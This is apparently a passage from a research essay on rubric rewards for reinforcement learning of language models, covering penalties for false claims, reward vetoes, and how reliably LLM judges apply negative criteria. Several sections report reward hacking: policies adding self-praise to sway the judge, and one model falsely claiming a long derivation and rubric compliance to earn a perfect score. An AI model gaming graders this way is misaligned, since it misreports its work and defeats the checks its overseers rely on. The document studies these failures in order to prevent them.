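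Retrieval helps, but it also introduces errors. Two of the researchers behind the reproduction labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy trained on such verdicts would often lose reward for true statements that the search failed to support. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision dropped by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, a bigger difference than any training method made.

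A false item is easier to judge. If the key includes the fact that bicarbonate affects potassium and lists its denial as an error, the judge only has to check whether the response contains that denial. The item's writer supplies the knowledge, and can consult a reference or a specialist once and reuse the result throughout training.

Sentence-level checking must be repeated for every response. Besides grading the rubric, FORK's judge must match criteria to sentences, choose a threshold, look for repeats and check the facts. Chen and colleagues cut the time to check one response from two minutes to under five seconds, but the checking alone needed 32 H100 processors, as many as they used to update the policy.

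## What happened when penalties for errors were added

Writing rubric items for false statements takes work and is worthwhile only if the items change what a policy learns. In the most direct test, removing the penalties from a set of rubrics made no difference to the score. Later systems based penalties on faults in the policy's own responses, or let one confirmed error cancel all the credit a response had earned. Policies trained this way improved, but the penalties always came with other changes, and few of the penalties were for false statements.

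### Training with and without pitfalls

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the training rubrics with access to reference answers. The researchers then removed parts of the rubrics to see which mattered.

| Training rubric | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Essential items only | 34.9% |
| Everything except pitfalls | 37.2% |
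| Everything | 37.2% |
| Everything, without importance labels | 38.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models write poor pitfall items because they would have to anticipate the policy's most common or most serious errors, which often takes human intuition and expertise. These items may be too vague or irrelevant to penalize the responses that deserve it.

This is plausible, but another of their results doesn't fit it well. A policy trained on HealthBench's own rubrics, in which physicians wrote the penalties, scored 34.8%, while one trained on o3-mini's rubrics scored 35.9%. If poor pitfalls were the whole problem, the physicians' penalties should have helped, especially on a test that uses physicians' rubrics. A difference of about a point probably means little, though, because the policy trained on the full rubrics in the table scored 37.2%, and those rubrics were apparently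 made in the same way as the ones that led to 35.9%.

The test may have been unable to detect an improvement. Items that check correctness carry only 7.8% of HealthBench's weight, by Mahmoud and colleagues' count. If pitfalls had raised the satisfaction rate on those items by five percentage points, the overall score would have risen by about 0.4 points. A policy could therefore make noticeably fewer false claims and get almost the same score.

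The pitfalls may also have duplicated other items. Removing a "does not mention X" pitfall changes little if another item still rewards mentioning X.

The same paper also tests very broad penalties. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy on the same four generic, equally weighted criteria for every prompt. One criterion required the response to be free of factual errors and another required it to be concise, so about half the weight penalized faults. This policy did worse on HealthBench than those trained on prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to the generic criteria missing each prompt's particular requirements and failure modes. The result shows that general prohibitions can't replace a list of what the answer needs. It doesn't show whether they reduced false claims, because the score again mostly measured whether responses included the required content.

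### Criteria drawn from pairs of responses

A rubric item written before training may describe an error the policy never makes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) avoids this by writing new criteria during training. For each prompt, the method pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a comparison model, which is either the untrained model or the policy one step earlier. For each pair, o3-mini lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to the prompt's rubric.

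Like advocates of balanced keys, Rezaei and colleagues object that rubrics describe good qualities and neglect bad ones. Their instructions to o3-mini, however, allow only positive weights. Under GRPO, rewarding the policy for avoiding a specific error works like a penalty, but most of the new criteria in the published example ask for more content.

The example is a chemistry question about making 1,1,4,4-tetramethylcyclohexane, a ring-shaped hydrocarbon, from the small molecule glyoxal. A human expert wrote its 20-item rubric, which includes five false items in the full sense.

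| The response loses points if it claims | Points |
|---|---|
| An aldol condensation of glyoxal | −5 |
| That enough Grignard reagent adds two methyl groups to a ketone's carbonyl | −5 |
| That elimination of a diol forms only one double bond | −5 |
| That a pinacol coupling closes a six-membered ring from too few carbons | −8 |
| An impossible structure, such as 2,2-dimethyl-ethanedial | −10 |

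These five penalties total 33 points, compared with 51 for everything the rubric rewards, so the key is close to balanced. The penalties are also specific. For example, the molecule in the last row would need a carbon atom with five bonds, and an answer that proposes it loses twice as many points as a correct step in the synthesis earns.

With the untrained model as the comparison, the method added 13 criteria worth 43 points to this rubric. At most four, worth 14 points, are mainly about avoiding faults such as wrong chemical names or a sudden switch of language. The others reward content such as an economic analysis, a purification strategy and advice on scaling up. One rewards precise yields, temperatures and reaction times, which a small model that doesn't know them is likely to invent. The additions cut the false items' share of the total weight from 38% to 26%, making this key less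 balanced.

Training still improved the results when penalties for errors were added. Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,864 expert prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric. They also tested the trained model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Training rubric | Expert rubric score | Win rate | GPQA-Diamond |
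|---|---|---|---|
| Written by o3-mini | 37.1 | 46.4 | 36.6 |
| Written by experts | 39.2 | 51.8 | 36.2 |
| Experts' rubric plus fixed general criteria | 39.7 | 53.3 | 36.6 |
| Experts' rubric plus criteria from single responses | 40.9 | 57.1 | 33.6 |
| Experts' rubric plus criteria from pairs (untrained model) | 41.4 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Experts' rubric plus criteria from pairs (previous step) | 41.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

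None of these comparisons isolates the effect of penalties, but they show that new criteria can make answers more appealing without making the policy more accurate. Criteria from single responses raised the win rate by more than five points but lowered GPQA accuracy to 33.6%, below the untrained model's 34.7%.

The experiments by Rezaei and colleagues also allow a rough comparison of keys with and without penalties. The weights in the expert rubrics range from −10 to 10. The same experiment was run on general prompts, where the human-written rubrics have only positive weights, from 1 to 5. If negative items were a large part of what makes human rubrics good, their advantage over o3-mini's positive-only rubrics should be larger on the expert prompts. The advantage in rubric score was 2.1 points on the expert prompts and 2.2 on the general ones, and the advantage in win rate was 5.4 and 9.4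 points. This is weak evidence because the two sets of prompts differ in subject and difficulty, but it gives no sign that the penalties had much effect.

### Penalties for faults seen in training

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long answers with citations, using rubrics that could include negative criteria. During training, GPT-4.1 reads all the responses sampled for a prompt, along with the existing rubric and the search results, and proposes one to five new criteria, positive or negative. Its instructions for negative criteria are unusually close to what a balanced key needs. It must "focus on active mistakes vs missing features" and must not write positive and negative versions of the same criterion. The sample negative criterion penalizes confusing correlation with causation.

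After scoring, the method discards any added criterion on which every response got the same score. It ranks the rest by how much the scores vary and keeps only the top ones. This filters out penalties that GRPO can't learn from.

The ranking has two drawbacks for false items, though. Rare errors produce less variation, so items for more common differences replace them, however serious the errors are. Also, once the policy stops making an error on a prompt, all the responses score the same on that item and it is dropped, so nothing discourages the error from coming back until GPT-4.1 detects it again.

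Training without the added criteria lowered average performance by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on. But that comparison removed the positive and negative criteria together, and the positive ones reward new information found by searching, so it can't show how much the penalties contributed.

Shao and colleagues show the effect of a negative rubric item only in a small demonstration. It used one prompt, a request for a survey paper on retrieval-augmented generation, which lets language models consult documents. The starting rubric had one item, which checked for the first paper on the method. Some responses unexpectedly contained Python code. GPT-4.1 detected this and wrote penalties for irrelevant code, and a smaller share of responses then contained code than in a run that kept the original rubric. So a penalty based on observed behaviour can suppress that behaviour,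 at least when it is easy to spot. A wrong date or a misattributed finding would be much harder to spot than a block of code.

*RLAC* (2025) trains a second model, the critic, alongside the policy, so the critic can keep up as the policy's errors change. The critic reads each response and picks the criterion the response is most likely to fail, such as a fact that is probably wrong. An external check then decides whether it does fail. This is like using a key with one false item, written after the response instead of before it. *RLAC* reports better results than competing methods on factual writing and programming, with much less checking, and its ablations indicate that training the critic was essential. These results are encouraging evidence for penalizing actual errors, but weak evidence about lists written in advance.

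### Penalties that cancel everything

A veto prevents a response from offsetting a false claim with credit earned elsewhere. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Half the reward depends on the final answer and half on the positive rubric items, but a single confirmed pitfall reduces the whole reward to zero. A response with the right answer and 80% of the rubric credit would normally get 0.9, but with one confirmed pitfall it gets 0.

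The threshold formula shows how strong this is. Suppose a response has already earned a reward of $R$, and the policy is considering one more claim. A true claim earns $a$ with probability $h$, and a false one triggers the veto with probability $k$. The penalty is now $R$ itself, so the claim raises the expected reward only when the probability that it is true satisfies

$$p > \frac{kR}{ha + kR}.$$

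The table assumes that a credited claim earns 0.04 and that the key covers 30% of true claims.

| Chance that the key catches a false claim | Threshold if penalty equals credit | Threshold with veto, $R$ = 0.1 | Threshold with veto, $R$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 45% | 83% |
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 33% |

A veto can therefore discourage guessing even when the key catches few errors. But its effect depends on how much reward the response would otherwise earn, so it makes the policy cautious in good answers and much less so in poor ones. It also makes false alarms more harmful. If a rubric has five pitfalls and the judge wrongly confirms each one 2% of the time, about one in ten faultless responses loses all its reward.

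Tian and colleagues didn't test the veto separately. Their ablation compares three rewards by average accuracy on four general and academic benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66.25 |
| Answer and rubric, one score per response | 67.74 |
| Answer and rubric, with credit assigned to parts of the response | 68.04 |

The gain of 1.5 to 1.8 points could come from the positive items, the veto or both. The main rubric run also used different batch sizes from the answer-only run, which may have affected the result. These benchmarks check final answers, so they don't measure whether the model's image descriptions contained fewer false statements.

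The pitfalls might have been better if they had been based on the model's own mistakes. Tian and colleagues already had a supply of these, because they sampled eight responses to every question to estimate its difficulty. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics from only the image, the question and the reference answer.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) vetoes responses for faults found during training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring response with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the response gamed a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the trick. Any response that breaks such a rule gets a reward of zero. If the judge finds no gaming, it adds a criterion for the most important difference in quality between the two answers.

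Of the methods in the main comparison, including the one from Rezaei and colleagues, only CARE kept improving against GPT-4.1's answers through all 300 training steps. That result reflects both kinds of change. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, a version with only the repairs against gaming beat a model fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's answers, while most of the other rubric methods did not. The repairs therefore seem to help on their own, but they mostly target tricks rather than falsehoods.

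Self-praise is one such trick. Rezaei and colleagues recount that *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) found policies adding sentences about how relevant their own advice was, which often persuaded the judge. Li, Song and colleagues cite the same paper as an earlier case where a veto worked. A veto suits self-praise better than it suits disputed medical claims, because good answers almost never need self-praise and a strict rule against it does little harm.

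*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a gentler veto. When a check finds a known exploit in an image, the image's preference reward is cancelled, but only if it is positive. Avoiding the exploit adds no reward, so the check doesn't create a new target for the policy. The drawback, much as with a floor at zero, is that an image whose preference reward is already zero or negative gets no further penalty for the exploit.

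### How to write a false item

Developers can take false items from errors in the policy's own responses, change one detail in a true statement, or invent plausible claims. For example, a short key might cover how John Snow showed that cholera spreads through water. In 1854, Snow, a London physician, linked an outbreak in Soho to a pump on Broad Street. He also compared the customers of two water companies, one of which drew water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames.

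| True item (+5) | False item (−5) | Source of the false item |
|---|---|---|
| Cases were already falling when officials removed the pump handle | Removing the handle ended the outbreak | A common error, which sampled responses would probably contain |
| Southwark and Vauxhall's customers died at a higher rate than Lambeth's | Lambeth's customers died at the higher rate | A near miss, with the names swapped |
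| Snow inferred the cause without identifying the organism | Snow identified the cholera bacterium in the pump's water | A plausible invention |

In the second pair, the false item removes the incentive to guess. A policy that guesses at random which company had more deaths will be right half the time. Guessing gains 2.5 points on average with only the true item, and nothing with both items. If the policy has a 70% chance of being right, naming a company still gains 2 points on average, so the pair doesn't discourage answers that are probably correct.

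An item that takes off 5 points if the response "does not mention that cases were already falling" penalizes an omission despite its negative weight, as the bicarbonate pitfall does. A response that credits the handle with ending the outbreak can avoid the penalty by adding that cases were already falling, even though the two statements fit together badly. The prompt behind the RaR medical rubrics includes a similar sample pitfall, which penalizes a response that "does not mention identifying (B) as the correct answer", and a sample optional item that rewards stating that the answer is (B).

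The best errors to penalize come from sampled responses, because the developer knows that the policy makes them. The developer could sample responses from the starting model, check their claims against a reliable source, and keep the false ones that recur. An error that appears in one response in 20 will appear in just over half of groups of 16 responses, often enough for GRPO to learn from it. The developer would have to repeat this during training, because new errors will replace the old ones.

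Near misses take less work to produce, since a language model can write them from the true items. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a similar method to write wrong options for multiple-choice questions. Its instructions require each wrong option to be false for the given source, plausible in another case, and as specific as the right one. This standard is sensible for false items too, because models often confuse details from similar cases. However, a near miss can seem plausible but never appear in a response, so the developer should still check how often it does.

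Inventions are the least reliable source because a policy might never produce the one on the list. A developer could get closer to the over-claiming technique by putting the invention in the prompt, for example by asking about a study that doesn't exist, and having the key penalize any response that describes the study's findings.

An item can catch more errors if it is worded to cover a whole class of them. The chemist who wrote the glyoxal rubric described the class of impossible molecules and gave one example. The item about ring closure likewise covers any proposal with too few carbons. Items like these increase the chance of catching a false claim, and the judge still doesn't have to assess everything in the response. They work best where a short rule separates right from wrong, as in chemistry or arithmetic, and less well for historical details.

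The claim in a false item must also actually be false, or the item would teach the policy to avoid a true statement. Shao and colleagues had a model with web search check the factual statements in their rubric criteria. Criteria written without searching scored 94% for accuracy, and those written during training, with search results available, scored 100%. The item should also apply only when the response asserts the claim as true, so that an answer can mention the pump-handle myth to correct it without being penalized.

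### How the tests compare

The effect of a penalty should depend on whether it targets errors the policy actually makes, how often it applies, how large it is, and whether points gained elsewhere can offset it. The table compares the main tests on these points, including four from earlier sections.

| Penalty | Based on | How often it applies | Weight | Can other credit offset it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
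| Pitfalls, Gunjal and colleagues | Reference answers | Unknown | Small or moderate | Yes |
| Experts' false items, Rezaei and colleagues | Expert knowledge | Unknown | Up to twice a correct step | Yes |
| Added negative criteria, Shao and colleagues | Sampled responses | In some responses but not all | No grading by seriousness | Yes |
| Pitfall veto, Tian and colleagues | Image, question and reference answer | Unknown | All credit | No |
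| Rules against gaming, CARE | Top-scoring response | At least once, when added | All credit | No |
| Reweighted absence items, Ryu and colleagues | Original rubric | Rarely for false claims | High | With difficulty |
| General criteria, Ryu and colleagues | Any falsehood or padding | Probably in most responses | About 6% of the total | Yes |
| Needless tests, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Original checklist | Probably rarely | Under 1% of the total | Yes |
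| Failure clauses, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Original checklist, mostly omissions | Unknown | Credit for one dimension | Only from other dimensions |

Few of these tests changed the penalties and nothing else, and those that did used no false items drawn from the policy's own errors.

The threshold formula implies that a penalty should have little effect if it is very small or is rarely applied to false claims. This is enough to explain most of the disappointing results.

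The more successful systems are harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues' method finds faults the policy really has but lets other credit offset them. Tian and colleagues' veto can't be offset, but it relies on guesses about what the policy will get wrong. CARE comes closest to having all four features, but it applies them to gaming. None of these experiments varied the share of false items while holding everything else fixed.

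Shao and colleagues' system could supply the false items for such an experiment with fairly small changes. GPT-4.1 already receives the sampled responses and the documents they drew on, so it could list specific statements that the documents contradict. The system would also have to keep each item after the policy stops making the error.

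## Whether judges can apply negative items

A false item works only if the judge can apply it. If the judge overlooks the claim, the item has no effect, and if the judge reports a claim that the response never made, the policy loses reward it should have kept. Judges might do worse on such items than on ordinary ones because they are too ready to say that something is present, or because they misread criteria that describe a fault or contain a "not", as people do on questionnaires. Weak judges do give credit too freely. The evidence on misreading is less clear, and much of it concerns wordings that a false item doesn't need.

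### Credit for content that isn't there

Before choosing their training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidates grade the untrained model's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each verdict with the majority verdict of their three frontier models.

| Judge | Medical: agreement | Medical: wrongly "met" | Medical: wrongly "not met" | Science: wrongly "met" | Science: wrongly "not met" |
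|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The three medical figures in each row add up to about 100%, so the errors are shares of all verdicts, not the rate at which a judge passes unmet criteria. That rate can be roughly estimated from the untrained model, which satisfied about 30% of the rubric weight on the medical test prompts. If it also met about 30% of the criteria here, Qwen3-30B-A3B passed roughly half of the unmet ones (37.1 out of 70). On the same assumption, GPT-OSS-120B passed about 7% of the unmet criteria and rejected about 11% of the met ones, so it has no clear bias toward "met".

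Judges can be far more lenient when they have to know whether something is correct. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and letting any four judges veto an item raised that to 30.9%.

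These judges had to work out for themselves what was wrong with a program. A false item names the error in advance, so a judge applying one should have an easier job, though the study didn't test that.

Judges can make mistakes even when checking whether a response contains required content. In an example from *MetaRubric*, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. *MetaRubric* uses the term "vacuous credit" for a high score on a criterion when the required information or action is completely absent.

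The researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit on some criterion during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each, one with everything that satisfied the criterion deleted and a control with only generic statements deleted. Two judges then graded the originals and the edited versions.

| Judge | Credit kept after deleting the required content | Credit kept after deleting generic statements |
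|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o-mini withdrew credit in fewer than one case in five after the content it was supposed to check was removed. Some of the responses may have earned their credit vacuously and given GPT-5.5 little to delete, so the figures may overstate how poorly these judges detect missing content in general, but these are the responses a policy learns from.

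A single mistake of this kind can reverse what the policy learns from a response. If a response scores 0.55 in a group that averages 0.50, GRPO makes it more likely. But if 0.10 of that score is vacuous, the correct score is 0.45, and GRPO should have made the response less likely.

### What training does with a judge's mistakes

Error rates on ordinary responses understate the problem, because training makes responses that fool the judge more common. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 training steps which criteria the training judge had begun to credit since the last check, and calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

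| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the apparent progress was illusory. This estimate is cautious, because a credit counts as false only if all three panel models reject it. But newly credited criteria will always contain a disproportionate number of random mistakes, since a judge whose verdict changes at random produces a "new" credit. The rise in the false share during training is therefore better evidence than its level. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still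 improving at the end.

Yang and colleagues found as much over-crediting in their own runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Late in training, it credited their 8-billion-parameter medical model with about 40% of all criteria that the stronger judge rejected, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 58%. Randomly dropping half of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always earn reward, reduced these figures only to 37% and 55%.

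Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 undeserved credits, and sorted the explanations into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted some of them as enough. In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the response had only implied it or left it out. In the other 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related concept or anything on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

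Every item in these data sets had a positive weight, so the effect of the same habits on false items is unknown. The cholera key, for example, has an item that deducts points for saying that removing the pump handle ended the outbreak. A judge that matches by topic might take those points from any response that discusses the handle, including one that corrects the myth. The policy would then probably learn to avoid the subject.

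Some policies learn to write about the rubric instead of satisfying it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then trained it on RubricHub's science rubrics with Qwen3-32B as the judge. By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses. When one prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, the model described a derivation, claimed that its response was at least 7,000 words long and declared that it met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave the response a perfect score.

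Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses and told it not to give credit merely for claims of correctness or compliance. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In a comparison run, the model had first learned from the larger model's word-by-word corrections of its attempts. Only 1.7% of its responses were flagged, and its score went from 0.894 to 0.889.

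Once instructed to, the judge could evidently distinguish a derivation from a boast. Better instructions may therefore prevent much of the over-crediting without a more expensive judge. False items would not have helped here, because a response that says almost nothing about physics makes no false statements about it. Better grading also can't fix the key, since answers got worse under the strong judge too.

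### When a lean toward "present" cancels out

Balanced keys might still protect the reward from a lenient judge, the way balanced questionnaires protect scores from people who agree with everything. That depends on the wording of the items.

Suppose a judge always detects content that is present, but reports absent content as present 20% of the time. It grades an empty response on five presence items worth 1 point each and five items about falsehoods.

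| Wording of the other five items | Correct total | Average total from this judge | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other items | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| "States the falsehood", −1 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Avoids the falsehood", +1 each | 5 | 6 | +1 |

The judge leans toward "yes" and gives the response one undeserved point on the presence items. If the other items name the falsehoods, the same lean makes the judge wrongly find one of them and deduct a point, which cancels the undeserved one. If they ask whether the response avoids the falsehoods, the right answer is "yes" every time, so the lean causes no errors on these items and the undeserved point remains.

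More generally, let a key have $n$ presence items and $m$ false items. Suppose a response asserts $T$ of the true statements and $F$ of the false ones, and let $e$ be the rate at which the judge wrongly says "yes". With the falsehoods named, the average score is

$$(1-e)(T-F) + e\,(n-m).$$

With avoidance wording it is

$$(1-e)(T-F) + e\,n + m.$$

In the first formula, the judge's lean adds to the score only to the extent that presence items outnumber false ones, as acquiescence does on a questionnaire. In the second, it adds to the score no matter how many false items there are.

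If $e$ is the same for every response, the two formulas differ only by a constant, which has no effect under GRPO. The wording matters when the policy can change $e$, for example by writing vaguely. Suppose a response asserts three of the five true statements and none of the five false ones, and vagueness raises $e$ from 20% to 40%. Its average score then rises from 8.4 to 8.8 with avoidance wording, which rewards the vagueness, but falls from 2.4 to 1.8 when the items name the falsehoods.

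This is a real argument for naming the fault, but it assumes that the judge is equally lenient on both kinds of item and that their weights match, which may not be true. If the judge wrongly reports true content as present 20% of the time but specific falsehoods only 5%, the five false items subtract a quarter of a point instead of a whole one.

The lean must also be toward the answer "yes". A judge that gives the response the benefit of the doubt will wrongly answer "yes" to "recommends 150 mEq" and "no" to "recommends 780 mEq". Both mistakes raise the score, and rewording the items can't remove them. On a key with only positive items, a lean toward "yes" and a lean toward leniency produce the same answers, so the RubricHub results can't distinguish them. The feedback on student programs can't either, because "valid" was both the affirmative answer and the lenient one.

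When the errors cancel on average, a balanced key removes the bias, but it adds some noise because they don't cancel in each response. For the empty response, the random error on five presence items has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and adding five false items raises it to 1.3.

The noise could be serious because most responses won't contain any given falsehood. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the effect of a judge's errors depends on how often the right answer is "yes". For instance, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones will overrate a model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrate one above 75%.

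For a false item, the judge's correct answer is nearly always "no". Suppose 5 responses in 100 make the false claim, and the judge has the error rates estimated above for GPT-OSS-120B. It penalizes between four and five of those responses, but also almost seven of the 95 that don't make the claim, so about three in five of its penalties are mistakes. I expect fewer false alarms on a narrowly worded falsehood than on a typical RubricHub criterion, but a developer should measure the rate.

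### Which way judges lean

Language models don't seem to share the human habit of agreeing. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o, binary questions about legal texts and requested one-word answers. Some versions offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Others asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, or whether the model disagreed. In English, switching from two options to a plain yes-no question made all five models give the second answer ("no", equivalent to "void") more often, by 31% to 203%. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

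Braun concludes that in English the models lean toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The counts support only part of that. When GPT-4o saw both options, it chose the first on 2,129 of 3,394 English questions. If it were consistent, it would answer "no" that many times when asked whether it disagreed with the first option, but it did so 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often on that version than their earlier choices implied. Under both wordings, the models rejected the statement in the question more often. A judge with that tendency would withhold credit on presence items and overlook some falsehoods.

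The direction varies widely between models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who "must be at the party" is probably there. They compared each model's accuracy when the right answer was "yes" with its accuracy when the right answer was "no".

| Model | Accuracy when "yes" is right, minus accuracy when "no" is right |
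|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | +0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | −0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.32 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.66 |

Only nine of the 29 did better than chance on both kinds of question. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, which probably made the leans larger than in a judge that reasons first.

Results from such questions don't transfer directly to rubrics. The Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters tended to answer "no" on the logic questions, yet the closely related Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most lenient judge in the RubricHub comparison. The over-crediting probably comes more from loose matching of content than from a fixed preference for one word.

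This weakens the comparison with acquiescence but not the case for naming the fault. If a judge misses the same fraction $f$ of the truths and the falsehoods in a response, and invents none, the average score with the falsehoods named is $(1-f)(T-F)$. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so no response gains an advantage. Naming the falsehoods therefore helps whether a judge leans towards marking things present or absent, provided the lean is about equally strong for truths and falsehoods.

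### Reversed and negated criteria

A more direct test is to reverse a criterion and see whether the verdict reverses too. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 1,000 HealthBench conversations with responses from two small models, Gemma and Llama. Mistral-7B rewrote one criterion per conversation to mean the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged the same response under both versions.

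| Outcome | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

A judge that agreed with everything would have said "satisfied" both times. This one said "violated", so it leaned heavily toward rejection.

I doubt that all of those double rejections are mistakes. The opposite of "advises the patient to take ibuprofen" might be "advises the patient not to take ibuprofen", and a response that never mentions ibuprofen fails both. Questionnaire items worded as opposites have the same problem. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the items in each pair had opposite meanings, but a response that omits the advice can still fail both.

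Their other experiment avoids this difficulty by changing the response. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. Over 493 such pairs, the judge got both verdicts right 37.7% of the time and both wrong 17.8% of the time. In the remaining pairs, it gave both answers the same verdict, "satisfied" about as often as "violated". Some of the answers may not have done what Mistral-7B intended, but a judge this inaccurate shouldn't be used for grading. The judge is also small and dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current judges.

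Bagaria and colleagues also found that criteria containing words like "not" and "fail" tended to receive negative verdicts, and that a classifier could predict verdicts from the criterion alone. This could occur without bias, because many such criteria describe faults, and if most responses don't commit them, "not met" is usually the right verdict.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, changed the phrasing of criteria while keeping their meaning fixed. They wrote 12 criteria for conversations in which a helper supports someone in distress, each in four forms: an affirmative requirement, a negated sentence with the same meaning, a requirement with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice"), and the same requirement with an exception. Six inexpensive models judged 60 translated conversations and 144 short constructed cases, using rubrics in Korean and in English.

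The odds that two judges would disagree were 5.6 times as high for negated, conditional and exception items combined as for affirmative items. Individual judges also gave contradictory verdicts on the affirmative and negated forms of the same criterion in 14.1% of cases with Korean rubrics and 12.1% with English ones. One verdict in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 7% of the Korean verdicts and 6% of the English verdicts on these items were mistakes. Some of this inconsistency is random, because the models sometimes changed their answers when asked the same question again.

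In one case, a counselor ended a conversation with a summary. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the judge, correctly marked the affirmative criterion as met. The negated form required that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". The judge wrote that the counselor had summarized, but returned the verdict "violated". A developer who read only the explanation would have thought the judge was right.

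Claude Opus 5.5, which Han and Kim ran as a stronger reference model, changed its verdict between the two forms in 3.5% of the constructed cases with Korean rubrics and in none with English ones. It was larger and was allowed to reason, so the study can't show which of these helped. The study used no human labels, and Claude wrote all the materials, including the items that Claude models then judged.

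These results are weaker evidence against false items than they seem. The counselor item is a double negative because a negated sentence needs a second negative to mean the same as an affirmative requirement. In the terms of the questionnaire research, it resembles "I am not quiet", which is negated but not reversed and so has little to recommend it. A false item can resemble "I am quiet", which has no "not" to overlook, and Han and Kim didn't test items of that kind.

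Avoidance items are closer to what Hasan and colleagues tested. "Does not fabricate eligibility criteria" is a negated requirement, and the judge has to answer "yes" when it finds no fabrication. They also found that the form of a negation can matter more than its meaning. Their 29 models averaged 52.3% accuracy on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% on the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". Some of that gap arises because "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, which wouldn't happen in a rubric.

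### Writing the item and testing the judge

The evidence favours stating the fault affirmatively and deducting points when the judge finds it. For the cholera key, that means using "States that removing the pump handle ended the outbreak" at −5 rather than "Does not state that removing the pump handle ended the outbreak" at +5. The two would have the same effect under GRPO if the judge were perfect, but with a real judge the affirmative version has two advantages. It avoids a "not", and if the judge is too ready to mark items as met, the undeserved deductions may offset undeserved points awarded on positive items.

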